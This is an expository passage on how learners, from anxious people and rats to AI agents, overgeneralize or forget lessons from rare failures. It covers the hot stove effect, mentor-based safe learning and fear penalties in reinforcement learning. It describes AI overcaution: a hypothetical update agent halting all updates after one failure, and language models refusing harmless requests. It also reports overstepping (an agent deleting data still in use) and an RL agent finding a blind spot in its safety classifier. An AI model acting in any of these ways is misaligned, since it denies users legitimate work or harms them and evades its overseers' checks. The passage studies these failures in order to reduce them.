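Some anxious people may also be more fearful of everything, without having a wider gradient. The final analysis in *Fear Generalization in Adolescent Anxiety Disorders* compared 15 anxious adolescents with 16 others. The anxious group rated their fear higher overall, but there was only weak evidence that their gradient had a different shape. This looks more like a threshold shift than a lesson applied too widely.

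Even a clearly wider gradient need not be a mistake. Participants had to find out that the intermediate rings were harmless, which the experimenters already knew. Raymond, Steele and Seriès (2017), in *Modeling Trait Anxiety*, point out that there is no objective rule for when anxiety is appropriate, because it depends on what a person has learned about danger over a lifetime. Someone who has often found that dangers come in broad classes has reason to expect the next one to be broad too. We could call that person's gradient too wide only if we knew how broad the dangers in their life really are.

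### Confusion and transferred value

A lesson can spread because the learner mistakes one thing for another, or because it sees the difference but expects the same outcome. The update agent might misread version 21 as version 20, or it might read the number correctly and still expect a crash. More accurate reading would prevent only the first kind of spread. Psychologists call the first process perceptual generalization and the second value-based generalization, where value means how good or bad the learner expects the outcome to be.

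*Value generalization in human avoidance learning* (Norbury, Robbins and Seymour, 2018) tested how avoidance spreads to similar situations. Participants saw flower-like shapes that differed in spikiness. Two shapes were dangerous and one was safe. If a participant did nothing when a dangerous shape appeared, a painful shock followed 80% of the time. Pressing an escape button prevented the shock, but every five presses added one shock at the end of the block. Each press therefore added the equivalent of a fifth of a shock, so pressing reduced the expected number of shocks only if the shape had more than a one in four chance of being dangerous.

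On a few trials, the researchers showed a harmless shape that closely resembled a dangerous one. The day before, they tested how well each of the 26 people in the laboratory group could tell such shapes apart, then chose harmless shapes that the person could distinguish from the dangerous ones 75% of the time. Another 482 people did the task online and lost 10 cents instead of receiving a shock. Everyone in the online group saw the same similar shapes, which the researchers had chosen using results from a pilot group.

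The laboratory group escaped from the neighbouring shapes on 22% of trials, about what confusion alone would produce. The online group did so on 63%. To test whether something besides confusion was involved, the researchers fitted three learning models to the sequence of choices. The first included only a 25% chance of confusing neighbouring shapes. The second also let the expected outcome spread to similar shapes along a bell-shaped curve, and the third let the width of that curve differ between bad and harmless outcomes. The third model had an 82% chance of being the most common in the population that the laboratory group represented, and was almost certain to be the most common in the population that the online group represented.

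In both groups, participants generalized from bad outcomes more than ten times as widely as from harmless ones (a width of 0.75 against 0.03 in the laboratory, and 0.70 against 0.06 online). They became wary of similar shapes after a shock from one, but learned little about other shapes when one proved harmless. Escaping made this wariness harder to correct, because participants who escaped got no shock whether or not the shape was dangerous.

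Among the online participants, scoring one standard deviation higher on a general anxiety questionnaire was associated with an 11% wider spread of value from bad outcomes. Anxiety had no clear relation to the spread from harmless outcomes. The online figures are less reliable than the laboratory ones because nobody checked how well each person could see the shapes on their own screen. If participants confused the shapes more often than the model assumed, some of the estimated spread could have been due to that confusion.

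*Increased generalisation in trait anxiety is driven by aversive value transfer* (Verra, Spitzer and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by testing eyesight in every session of an online study. The 140 participants, none with a current diagnosis of mental illness, learned that one flower-like shape sometimes came with a recorded scream. They then rated how likely each of nine shapes was to come with the scream. The researchers varied the chance of a scream (25%, 50% or 75%) and adjusted the shapes so that participants could tell neighbouring shapes apart either 60% or 80% of the time.

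The individual ratings made it possible to distinguish the two processes. Someone who merely confuses two shapes should sometimes give the new shape the old one's full rating and sometimes rate it at zero, while someone who transfers value should give it an intermediate rating, even when sure that it is new. The value-based model was the better fit for 85% of the gradients, and the perceptual model was the better fit for the other 15%. Verra and colleagues acknowledge that the question may have favoured value-based answers because it asked people to estimate a probability.

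The value-based model also fitted better in people with higher trait anxiety (a lasting tendency to feel anxious), but the correlation was only about 0.1, so anxiety accounted for roughly 1% of the differences between people in how well the two models fitted. The total amount of generalization had a similarly weak correlation with anxiety, and the researchers found no overall effect of anxiety on the model's measure of width. In both studies, anxious people transferred bad expectations somewhat more readily, but neither gives evidence that anxiety explains most of the spread.

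Many participants in Verra and colleagues' study ignored similarity and had apparently formed a theory about what made the flowers dangerous. In 63% of the gradients that the value-based model fitted better, ratings kept rising towards one end of the range, so people rated the spikiest or the roundest flower as more dangerous than the one that had screamed. Of the people who mostly answered this way, 76% said afterwards that they had worried about an even more dangerous flower, compared with 21% of the others.

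### What one illness teaches a rat

All these experiments used mild harms and repeated them. Lissek and colleagues' participants called the shock highly uncomfortable but not painful. In Stegmann and Gamer (2025), *The impact of inherently aversive contexts on visuocortical processing of generalized threat*, 52 people received shocks set to cause mild pain, and a shock followed the danger cue on all 18 of its training trials. A severe mistake is far worse and may happen only once. Verra and colleagues cite earlier work in which learning from stronger threats spread further, so the lesson from a severe mistake could well spread further than these experiments suggest.

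Food poisoning is a closer match. An animal that falls ill after eating something new may refuse that flavour from then on. *Florida State University's Conditioned Taste Aversion*, a set of lecture slides, describes this learning as dramatic after a single trial. In the slides' example, someone who gets sick after drinking scotch comes to avoid scotch, but not the band or the car they encountered closer to the time of the illness.

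John Garcia and Robert Koelling studied this selectivity in rats in 1966. The rats drank sweet water while a light and a noise came on. Some then received a shock, and others became ill from X-rays. When the researchers tested the cues separately, the shocked rats avoided the bright, noisy water but not the sweet water, and the sick rats did the opposite (Garcia, 1981). The researchers later repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a particular size, and illness made them avoid pellets with a particular taste.

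The original experiment lacked important controls, according to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective by a researcher whose laboratory later supplied them. Even without those controls, the crossed result rules out some simple explanations, such as the rats failing to notice one kind of cue, since each kind produced avoidance in one of the groups.

The rats behaved as if they knew in advance which features could have caused which kind of harm. This ruled out some features before similarity could matter. A sick rat had no reason to avoid other bright or noisy places, however closely they resembled the one where it drank. The hosting company's engineers can limit a lesson in the same way, because they know that a year in a folder's name cannot make a program use the folder. They can ignore the year and look for open connections.

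Such knowledge can also lead an animal to the wrong cause. Garcia's rats avoided the sweet water, although it was harmless and X-rays had made them ill. Expecting food or drink to be the cause works well where illness usually comes from something the rat consumed, but it misled these rats in the laboratory.

### Asking whether the cause is the same

Samuel Gershman, Yael Niv and colleagues have developed a theory of how learners can work out how far a lesson should spread. In *latent-cause inference*, the learner assumes that hidden causes produce what it observes. In a new situation, it infers whether a cause it already knows or a new one is at work. It then applies what it learned from a past failure only to the extent that the two situations probably share a cause.

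In a common version of the theory, the learner gives each known cause a weight equal to the number of past cases it has assigned to that cause. It also reserves a small weight, α, for a cause it has never met. It then multiplies each weight by how likely that cause would be to produce what it now sees:

- known cause: (number of past cases) × (probability of the observation under that cause)
- new cause: α × (probability of the observation under an unknown cause)

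Suppose the update agent has successfully installed 99 updates, all on servers with a standard disk driver, and many of those servers ran version 20. The hundredth update, on a version 20 server with an unusual driver, fails. Let α be 1, and suppose that ordinary updates fail once in 2,000 times and that a new cause would produce a failure half the time. The ordinary cause then scores 99 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.05, and a new cause scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Based on the failure alone, the agent should be 91% sure that a new cause was responsible, and the unusual driver should make it more confident.

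The agent can apply the same method to the next server. Until it has seen some cases, it assumes that either driver is equally likely under any cause. If the next server has the unusual driver, the chance of the same fault is about 31%. If it has the standard driver, the chance is about 0.3%, even if it runs version 20. An agent that judged servers by their version would have been cautious about the wrong machines. Language models can make a similar mistake when they refuse harmless requests that share wording with dangerous ones.

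The number of causes a learner is willing to assume affects both kinds of error. If α is very large, the agent treats every failure as a special case and learns nothing from it about other servers. If α is close to zero, the agent groups the failure with the 99 successes and becomes more suspicious of all servers. It might then stop every update, as the sceptical agent did, even though only the servers with the unusual driver were in danger.

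The theory also explains why an animal's fear often returns after seeming to disappear. If shocks suddenly stop, the animal can attribute the safe period to a new cause and keep its old lesson for when the old cause returns. Gershman, Niv and colleagues tested this in rats by making the shocks gradually rarer, so that no sudden change would suggest a new cause. Fear returned less in these rats than in rats whose shocks had stopped all at once.

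Latent-cause inference still depends on which features the learner considers. The failed server may have differed from the other 99 in its disk driver, its owner and the hour of the update. An engineer could test whether the driver caused the failure by installing the update at another hour on a spare server with the same driver and no customer data. If the fault affects only some updates, the engineer would need to repeat the test several times.

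## How avoidance keeps a mistaken lesson alive

Suppose nobody tests the unusual disk driver, and the agent blames version 20 for the failed update and stops updating any server that runs that version. It will then never see such an update succeed, so it won't find out that version 20 wasn't the cause.

A diner who overrates a restaurant goes back and discovers the error, but one who underrates it stays away, so the error lasts. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses this example to illustrate what Denrell and March (2001) described as the *hot stove effect* in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March show that this difference in which errors get corrected can make people and organisations avoid risky or new options even if they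 have no particular dislike of risk or change.

### Quitting after one bad result

Suppose a risky option gains 2 points with probability 0.9 and loses 8 points with probability 0.1. On average it yields 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1 point, so it is better than the alternative, which always gives 0. A learner who doesn't know these odds tries the risky option, keeps a running average of the results, and quits for good once the average is negative.

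| First failure | Chance | Running average at that point | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try 1 | 10% | −8 | quits |
| Try 2 | 9% | −3 | quits |
| Try 3 | 8.1% | −1.3 | quits |
| Try 4 | 7.3% | −0.5 | quits |
| None in four tries | 65.6% | 2 | goes on |

The learner therefore abandons the better option within four tries with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A first failure on the fifth try only brings the average down to 0, so the learner continues. Some learners quit later, after several failures close together. In total, 4/9 of learners, or about 44%, eventually quit, by a standard result on random walks.

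If every learner had to make four tries, their estimates would average 1, the correct value. Because some quit early, the average is only about 0.1.

Reversing the payoffs gives a risky option that loses 2 points with probability 0.9 and pays 8 with probability 0.1, for an average loss of 1 point. Someone who wins 8 points on the first try will think highly of it and keep choosing it until their average turns negative. Every learner eventually quits this option, with a total loss of just 2 points. The same rule always leads learners to drop the bad option, but it also leads them to drop the good one 44% of the time.

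A more patient learner makes fewer mistakes about the good option. If the learner waits for 20 results before judging, the average will be negative only about 4% of the time. But 20 tries of the bad option lose 20 points on average instead of 2. Denrell and March make the same general point that slower or less precise learning protects good options but also makes a learner more likely to persist with bad ones. When a single failure can destroy a customer's database, that patience may be too risky.

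### Learners who only cut back

After a failure, the agent might update fewer version 20 servers instead of none. It would still get some evidence, but Denrell (2024) proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias remains.

In his example, an option's payoffs vary around an average of 0. A learner takes two samples, then ten more if the first two average above 0, but only one more if they don't. If the first two average 1, the ten new results lower the expected final average to 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, the one new result raises it only to −2/3. Good and bad starts are equally likely, so the estimates are too low on average. If the payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the estimates average −0.14, and 59% of learners end up with a negative estimate.

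The result holds for any distribution of payoffs, provided the learner takes more samples after a better start. A learner who took more samples after a worse start would err in the other direction. The bias shrinks as results accumulate. In Denrell's example, it grows in proportion to how much the payoffs vary, and payoffs vary a great deal when almost every result is a small gain but a rare one is a disaster.

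These learners average their results without allowing for how few they have. A Bayesian learner allows for this by staying closer to its starting belief when it has little evidence. Denrell finds that Bayesian estimates are correct on average, but most are still pessimistic. In one simulation, half of all options were below average, but 58% of the learners believed theirs was. The estimates were still correct on average because the pessimists had taken fewer samples, which made their estimates less extreme than those of the optimists.

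### Wrong estimates and sound decisions

A learner who gives up a good option may still have made the right decision, even though its estimate is wrong. Suppose the risky option is equally likely to be the good one above or a worse one that fails half the time and loses 3 points on average. If the first try fails, there is a five in six chance that the option is the worse one, and another try would lose about 2.3 points on average.

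Ten more tries would show fairly reliably whether the option is good or bad. They would lose 30 points if it is bad, so the expected loss from testing is 25 points. If the option is good, the learner can keep using it and gain 1 point per try. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the learner will have more than about 150 chances to use the option. With 20 chances left, the learner should quit, even though one in six learners who quit will give up a good option.

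Le Mens and Denrell (2011), in *Rational Learning and Information Sampling*, prove that people can make such systematic errors even if they process their information perfectly and know how they came to have it. This happens when they care about how good the outcome of each trial is as well as what they learn from it.

The number of times a choice will come up again matters for AI agents because many copies of a program may act on the same lesson. An engineer who looks after 20 servers can reasonably avoid version 20 for good, but a company whose agents will have 100,000 chances to install that version has much more to gain from checking whether they are right to avoid it.

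### How often people quit too soon

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, asked 42 Japanese undergraduates to choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One always gave 3 points. The other gave 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, averaging 3.2. The students saw only the points from the button they chose.

In this task, the hot stove effect makes the risky button look worse than it is. But people also tend to judge an option by a small sample of its results, and a small sample often contains no zeros, which makes the button look better than it is. In earlier experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, 48 people chose the risky button 63% of the time, so reliance on small samples appeared to be the stronger effect. Fujikawa's students chose it 48% of the time, and he concludes that the two effects are about equally important.

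Comparisons between separate experiments are weak evidence because the groups may have differed in other ways. The individual results are more striking. Three students pressed the better button only once in 400 rounds, and one pressed it twice. These four may have stopped pressing it after a bad result, although the totals don't show the results of those presses. Two others never tried it, so they can't have been reacting to a bad result from it.

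In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) note that researchers have found the effect surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single uncertain option. They suspected it would be stronger when learners must also work out which features of a situation are dangerous.

In one experiment, 101 people played beekeepers who decided whether to collect honey from hives. The 16 varieties of bee differed in four features, such as stripes and wings. Four varieties were dangerous because they combined two particular features, such as stripes and double wings. A person who was stung might blame the stripes alone and avoid all eight striped varieties. Four of those were friendly, so the person would give up a third of the available honey and never learn that those bees were safe.

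### Showing what the avoided option would have paid

Rich and Gureckis told half the participants what they would have gotten from each hive they avoided. The other half learned about a hive only if they tried to collect honey from it. In a final test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 81.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the second group. The second group's choices were also closer to a rule based on a single feature.

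The researchers ran a computer model of the same kind of task. The model developed the bias when it received feedback only on the options it chose, but not when it received the same amount of feedback at random. The bias developed because feedback was missing for exactly the options the model had misjudged.

The hosting company may already have the evidence that its agent lacks. When the agent declines an update, an engineer may install it by hand. If the company records how these updates turn out and shows the agent the successes as well as the failures, the agent can correct its belief without taking any risk itself.

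More information can also reveal the opposite error, too little caution. The better-informed beekeepers did not score significantly more points in the final test, partly because a few approached nearly every hive and were often stung. Fujikawa observes that people most clearly give rare outcomes too little weight in experiments that show them what the other option paid or let them sample it. An agent could likewise become too confident after seeing a long list of successful updates that is still too short to include a rare failure.

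### Cheap trials and planned reviews

A company that has restricted its agent can set a date to review the restriction. The company should decide in advance how many trials to run, because the bias in Denrell's example arises when early results determine how much more evidence the learner collects. It should also judge the option by the new trials alone. In the worked example, a learner who fails on the first try and then succeeds once still has an average of −3, and would quit again. A learner who judged twenty new tries separately would wrongly reject the good option only about 4% of the time.

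Twenty trials are far too few when a mistake is severe. The update agent should continue only if fewer than about 1 in 400 updates fail. To be 95% confident of that from trials alone, the company would need about 1,200 updates in a row without a failure. Running them on customers' servers while suspecting a fault would be reckless, but running them on copies of the servers would use little more than computing time. The copies have to share whatever caused the failure, such as the unusual disk driver.

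The agent also has to take the avoided action during the trials. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested this with reinforcement learning in text puzzles, where an agent has to choose the right tool to remove an obstacle. The usual tool works 80% of the time, but in a changed version of the puzzle it never works and a different tool does. A failure looks the same to the agent whether the tool has jammed or the puzzle has changed. Across 400 training runs, the researchers could predict whether the agent would learn to switch tools by estimating, before training, how often its attempts would include a success with the new one. By the same logic, an agent that refuses every deletion produces no successful deletions for training to reinforce, so its developers would have to supply some.

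### Learning from a mentor

Some actions are too dangerous to try even once, and there may be no copy of the system good enough to test them on. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of a choice between two unknown actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by acting can't tell which is which before choosing.

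In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), whenever the agent asks for help, a mentor shows it what they would do. The agent can then learn that an action is safe without trying it first, which stops the hot stove effect.

At each step t, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks. Let μₜ be the chance that the step passes without catastrophe, if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise its chance of surviving all T steps:

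μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's chance of surviving all T steps minus its own. In most of learning theory, total regret may keep growing as long as the average per step falls to zero. An agent could meet that standard while making 1,000 mistakes in a million steps, even if any one of them could be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret to approach zero as T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

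The agent never observes μₜ, because people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it has to apply each answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works for similar ones. If the agent is in situation x and copies what the mentor did in situation y, its chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step differs from the mentor's by at most

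L × (distance between x and y),

where L is a constant. They call this *local generalization*. If L is 0.1 and the distance is 0.02, copying the old answer adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

### Why asking is sometimes not enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that even with this assumption, no method can succeed in every environment. If the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor falls to zero, then in some environments the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

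They build such an environment by dividing the possible situations into many small sections. Each section has its own correct action, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. The sections outnumber the agent's questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Local generalization limits how dangerous each wrong guess can be, but the agent makes many of them.

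Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It gets answers in at most a tenth of the sections. In the rest, it guesses wrong about half the time, which makes at least 450,000 wrong guesses. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of 0.000025, so the chance of getting through all of them is less than 1 in 70,000.

The agent can do better if the mentor follows a learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's, and that it could learn the right one if mistakes were harmless. In one version of the theorem, the family must be simple enough that an opponent who picks the situations can force only a limited number of errors. The other version allows a richer family but requires that the situations not be concentrated too heavily in any small region.

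Their method combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a rule for when to ask the mentor. The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weights of those whose choices differ from the mentor's, and uses the weights to propose an action. The agent then looks for the most similar situation in which it has recorded the mentor taking that action. If that situation is close enough, the agent goes ahead. If not, it asks, does what the mentor does, and records the answer. It also asks at random occasionally to keep the weights up to date.

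The algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. A stricter check makes mistakes less dangerous but requires the agent to ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues choose the check's cutoff so that both regret and the rate of questions approach zero as the number of steps grows.

The theorem covers only avoiding catastrophe, so this agent might survive without accomplishing much. The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, adds rewards and compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but then acts independently. If the agent ruins its prospects at the start, its shortfall therefore includes everything the mentor goes on to earn. The researchers split this shortfall into two parts, one from ending up in worse situations than the mentor and one from choosing worse actions there.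 They prove that both parts stay small if the agent avoids irreversible harm nearly as well as the mentor, whatever the exact risks are. The average shortfall per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help then both fall to zero.

They may fall very slowly. In the sequel, the guaranteed rate of questions shrinks in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the guarantee brings the rate down to 1% after 100 million steps if n is 1, but only after 10⁴⁴ steps if n is 10. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. The researchers say that the method is not ready for practical use and that starting with a set of recorded examples could help considerably.

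### What counts as familiar

The agent that deleted shop_2023 would probably not have asked for help under this rule, because it had seen many old-looking names. It would have asked only if its measure of distance included whether a program was still using the data.

The sequel discusses a similar problem with medical images. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray looks almost the same as a 3.1 mm spot, but if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone will treat a dangerous case as familiar. The researchers reply that the agent doesn't need a full description of what makes cases similar, as long as it can tell how far a new case is from the nearest known one. But they also compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which remains a major unsolved problem. The assumption is still needed, because they prove that without it, catastrophe is unavoidable in some environments.

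*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns to detect and avoid states an agent can't get out of alone, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and to ask for help only when needed. However, the agent still has to recognise such states in time.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe an agent that needs no measure of distance. It earns rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is a large number. Once it is used to good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor. They prove that if L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a short computer program could recognise unless a mentor has caused it before. Each extra bit in that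 program doubles the L required. No computer could run this idealised agent exactly, and the researchers have not yet tested an approximation.

### What the mentor passes on

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against the mentor's chance of survival, so an agent with a reckless mentor can have almost no regret and still cause a catastrophe. If the mentor is an engineer with a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a fatal error at each step, the engineer has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well. Plaut and colleagues say high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

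The theory also assumes that the mentor always follows the same policy. A real engineer who gets a hundred questions a day may start approving requests without reading them. The agent would record these careless answers as evidence that the actions were safe.

A mentor can also be too cautious. Suppose the engineer was on duty when the version 20 server crashed and has refused to update that version ever since. The agent asks, sees the engineer refuse, and learns to refuse too. Its regret is zero because it does what the mentor does, but it has copied the engineer's hot stove effect. Similarly, the Ontario doctors who prescribed less warfarin after a patient bled could have passed on their caution to a trainee.

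The sequel describes a solution by Kosoy (2019) that applies only when there are finitely many possible situations and hypotheses. The agent can eventually do better than a mentor who makes poor choices, as long as the mentor never does anything unsafe and has some chance of choosing the best action. An engineer who occasionally updates a version 20 server, after making a backup, would give the agent the evidence it needs to correct its mistaken lesson.

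Ebtekar and Cohen build in regular opportunities like this. At random times, their agent lets one of several mentors take over for a while. The chance is 1 in 10 at step 1,000 and falls to 1 in 100 by step one million. Over time, the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor, so one engineer who still updates version 20 can make up for several who don't. But the agent can't tell good novelty from bad. It will permanently avoid a useful outcome that no mentor can achieve, even if it has never had a bad experience with it.

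The agent in the sequel learns only from its mentor's answers, so it doesn't learn from failures it survives. The sequel gives the example of someone who gets serious but not fatal food poisoning and is more careful about food afterwards. An agent without a mentor would have to work out for itself how much to change after such an experience.

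## Reinforcement learning with rare catastrophes

With reinforcement learning, an agent without a mentor can learn from its own failures, each of which brings a large negative reward. In the late 2010s, researchers found that agents could learn to avoid a disaster this way and then cause it again after more training.

### Why an agent forgets a disaster

Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, studied this problem in deep Q-networks, which had recently been trained to play Atari video games. A deep Q-network is a neural network that estimates, for each action, how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It stores its recent experiences in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it.

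Suppose the update agent learns like this, and its buffer holds the last 100,000 updates. Early in training it crashes 50 servers, so it learns to avoid risky updates. Each safe update then pushes an old record out of the buffer, and after another 100,000 updates the buffer contains no crashes. The agent now trains only on safe updates, but this training changes the weights that also produce its estimates for risky ones, and nothing stops those estimates from drifting upwards. Once they are high enough, the agent tries a risky update and crashes a server again.

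A larger penalty doesn't prevent this, because the penalty disappears along with the record of the crash. A buffer that kept everything would only slow the process. After ten million updates, the 50 crashes would make up one record in 200,000. If each training step used 32 records, only about one step in 6,000 would include a crash.

An agent that kept a separate estimate for every situation in a table would not forget, because training on one entry leaves the others unchanged. It would still be subject to the hot stove effect. The lack of new evidence about something an agent avoids can therefore preserve a mistaken lesson or erase a correct one.

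Lipton and colleagues showed the forgetting in Adventure Seeker, a simple game they designed. The agent stands on a hill that rises to the right and takes a small step left or right each turn. Higher positions earn more reward, but if the agent goes too far right, it falls off the edge and the game ends. It should climb until it nears the edge and then turn back. The agent quickly learned to do this, but with further training it began always moving right. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, it kept failing at a constant rate.

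*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) tested whether continued learning was the cause. In the video game Pong, the researchers defined a catastrophe as the agent's paddle coming too close to the bottom of the screen. One agent received a penalty larger than anything it could earn in a game, yet it kept making the forbidden move at a low but steady rate. The researchers penalized another agent for trying the move but always blocked it, and counted the attempts.

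| Forbidden moves attempted per game | Agent still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses moves partly at random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choice can't have been the main cause, because removing it did not reduce the attempts while the agent was still learning. The attempts became rarer only when the researchers set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to zero. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to the forbidden move kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten. Switching off learning stops these swings, but the agent can then learn nothing new, and an agent frozen while that probability was high would stay dangerous.

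Both studies used small networks and simple games, so their failure rates do not carry over to agents in 2026. But the same drift can happen whenever an agent keeps training on data that no longer include the disaster, so a company should repeat its safety tests after further training.

### A guard that stays in place

Saunders and colleagues had a person watch the agent play for about four hours and block every forbidden move. They then trained a classifier on these decisions to take over the blocking permanently, so that safety didn't depend on the agent remembering what to avoid. The classifier blocked every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agent still learned to play well.

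In a third game, Road Runner, the agent could die in more varied ways, and the system reduced deaths from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but did not eliminate them. An early version failed because dying at the right moment let the agent replay an easy level for more points. The agent eventually found a corner of the screen where the classifier didn't detect the danger.

This kind of guard can also be too cautious. The researchers suggest starting with a very low blocking threshold, which stops many harmless moves, and raising it until the agent can learn the task.

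Collecting examples of danger takes longer as the agent improves. In Pong, the classifier needed about 120 examples of forbidden moves. A new agent tried one in every 166 observations, and the person needed 0.8 seconds per observation, which comes to a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the move tried it only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting 120 examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days.

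### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues gave the agent a separate, lasting memory of danger and a second network that learns from it. They call the method *intrinsic fear*. It works in three steps:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the agent stores the last few states before it in a *danger buffer*. The number of states it stores is the *fear radius*. Earlier states from the same game go into a *safe buffer*.
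2. The second network, the *fear model*, trains on equal numbers of states from the two buffers. It learns to give values near 1 to dangerous states and near 0 to safe ones.
3. The agent subtracts a penalty from its estimate of an action's value if the action leads to a state that the fear model rates as dangerous.

In its ordinary form, leaving out the usual discount on later rewards, the agent trains its estimate towards the reward r it has just received plus the best estimate for the next state s′. With intrinsic fear, the target becomes

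r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′),

where Q is the agent's estimate, a′ is an action it could take next, F is the fear model's output and λ is the *fear factor*, which sets the strength of the penalty. In Adventure Seeker, the researchers set λ to 40. An output of 0.5 then takes 20 points off the target, although no single step can earn more than 1.

Catastrophes are rare, so the danger buffer can hold all of them, and safe experience never pushes them out. In Adventure Seeker, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling off the hill within 14 runs.

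The fear radius sets how many moves before a catastrophe count as dangerous, and it can be too small. In Cart-Pole, the researchers first tried a short radius, and some agents kept failing. Their fear models reacted only to the last five moves before a catastrophe, when it was too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked better. The successful agents' fear models often gave values between 0.1 and 0.5, indicating mild danger while the agents could still correct it. Replaying catastrophic states more often, without a danger zone, did not help.

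The fear model's output overstates the true probability of a catastrophe because half of its training examples are dangerous. If only one state in 1,000 comes shortly before a catastrophe, the model should give 0.5 to a state that is equally typical of both buffers, although the true chance is 0.001. Setting λ as though the output were the true probability will make the agent overreact to mildly suspicious states.

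The method can also leave an agent with too little caution. In the Atari game Asteroids, an agent trained with intrinsic fear scored more points with fewer deaths than one trained without it. In Seaquest, it scored more points but had about as many deaths, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have accepted deaths in exchange for points.

### How much reward fear can cost

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on how much reward an agent can lose through fear. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and let ε be the share of time that the best policy spends in the danger zone. If the fear model is accurate, an agent that does as well as possible under the fear penalty earns, on average, at most

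λε

less per step than the best policy.

The proof uses the fact that an agent could always follow the best policy and take the penalty, which would lower its reward by at most λε per step. If it chooses another policy, that policy must do at least as well once the penalties are subtracted from both. Its real reward is at least that high, because the penalties exist only in training.

Suppose λ is 1 and the best policy earns 0.8 per step. If ε is 0.01, the fearful agent will earn at least 0.79. If ε is 0.2, the theorem guarantees only 0.6, a quarter less than the best policy earns. A wider fear radius raises ε when it includes situations the agent must pass through to do good work. This would happen to the update agent if its danger zone covered every server running version 20 and a fifth of its useful work was on those servers.

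A strong penalty weakens the guarantee in the same way. When λ is 40 and ε is 0.025, the possible loss reaches 1, the most any step can earn. These are worst cases, and a real agent might lose much less. The theorem also limits only the reward lost through caution, not the number of catastrophes.

A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the harm they cause shrinks as the number of labelled states grows. The proof uses an upper bound on the model's error rate that contains a factor of 3,200. At 95% confidence, even the simplest useful family of fear models would need about 12,800 labelled states before that bound fell below 100%, so the theorem guarantees little for an agent that has just had its first accident.

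### Fear learned from examples

An agent might be able to learn to fear a disaster without experiencing it. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to teach an agent fear the way a parent warns a child. Their agent moves through a simulated street scene, sees only part of its surroundings, and earns a reward for reaching a goal. Some moves end the episode in "death", but the agent receives no penalty to learn from.

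The researchers trained a memory network on 38 short sequences that approach death and 38 that don't. The network subtracts reward when the similarity between the agent's recent views and a dangerous sequence exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold penalizes looser resemblances. The researchers compared this method with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with an earlier method that stores single images of danger. They ran each version five times for 1,000 episodes of up to 150 steps.

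| Method | Average steps per episode | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, low threshold (0.25) | 129 | 0.001 |
| Fear of sequences, middle threshold (0.60) | 135 | 0.000 |
| Fear of sequences, high threshold (0.95) | 108 | 0.001 |

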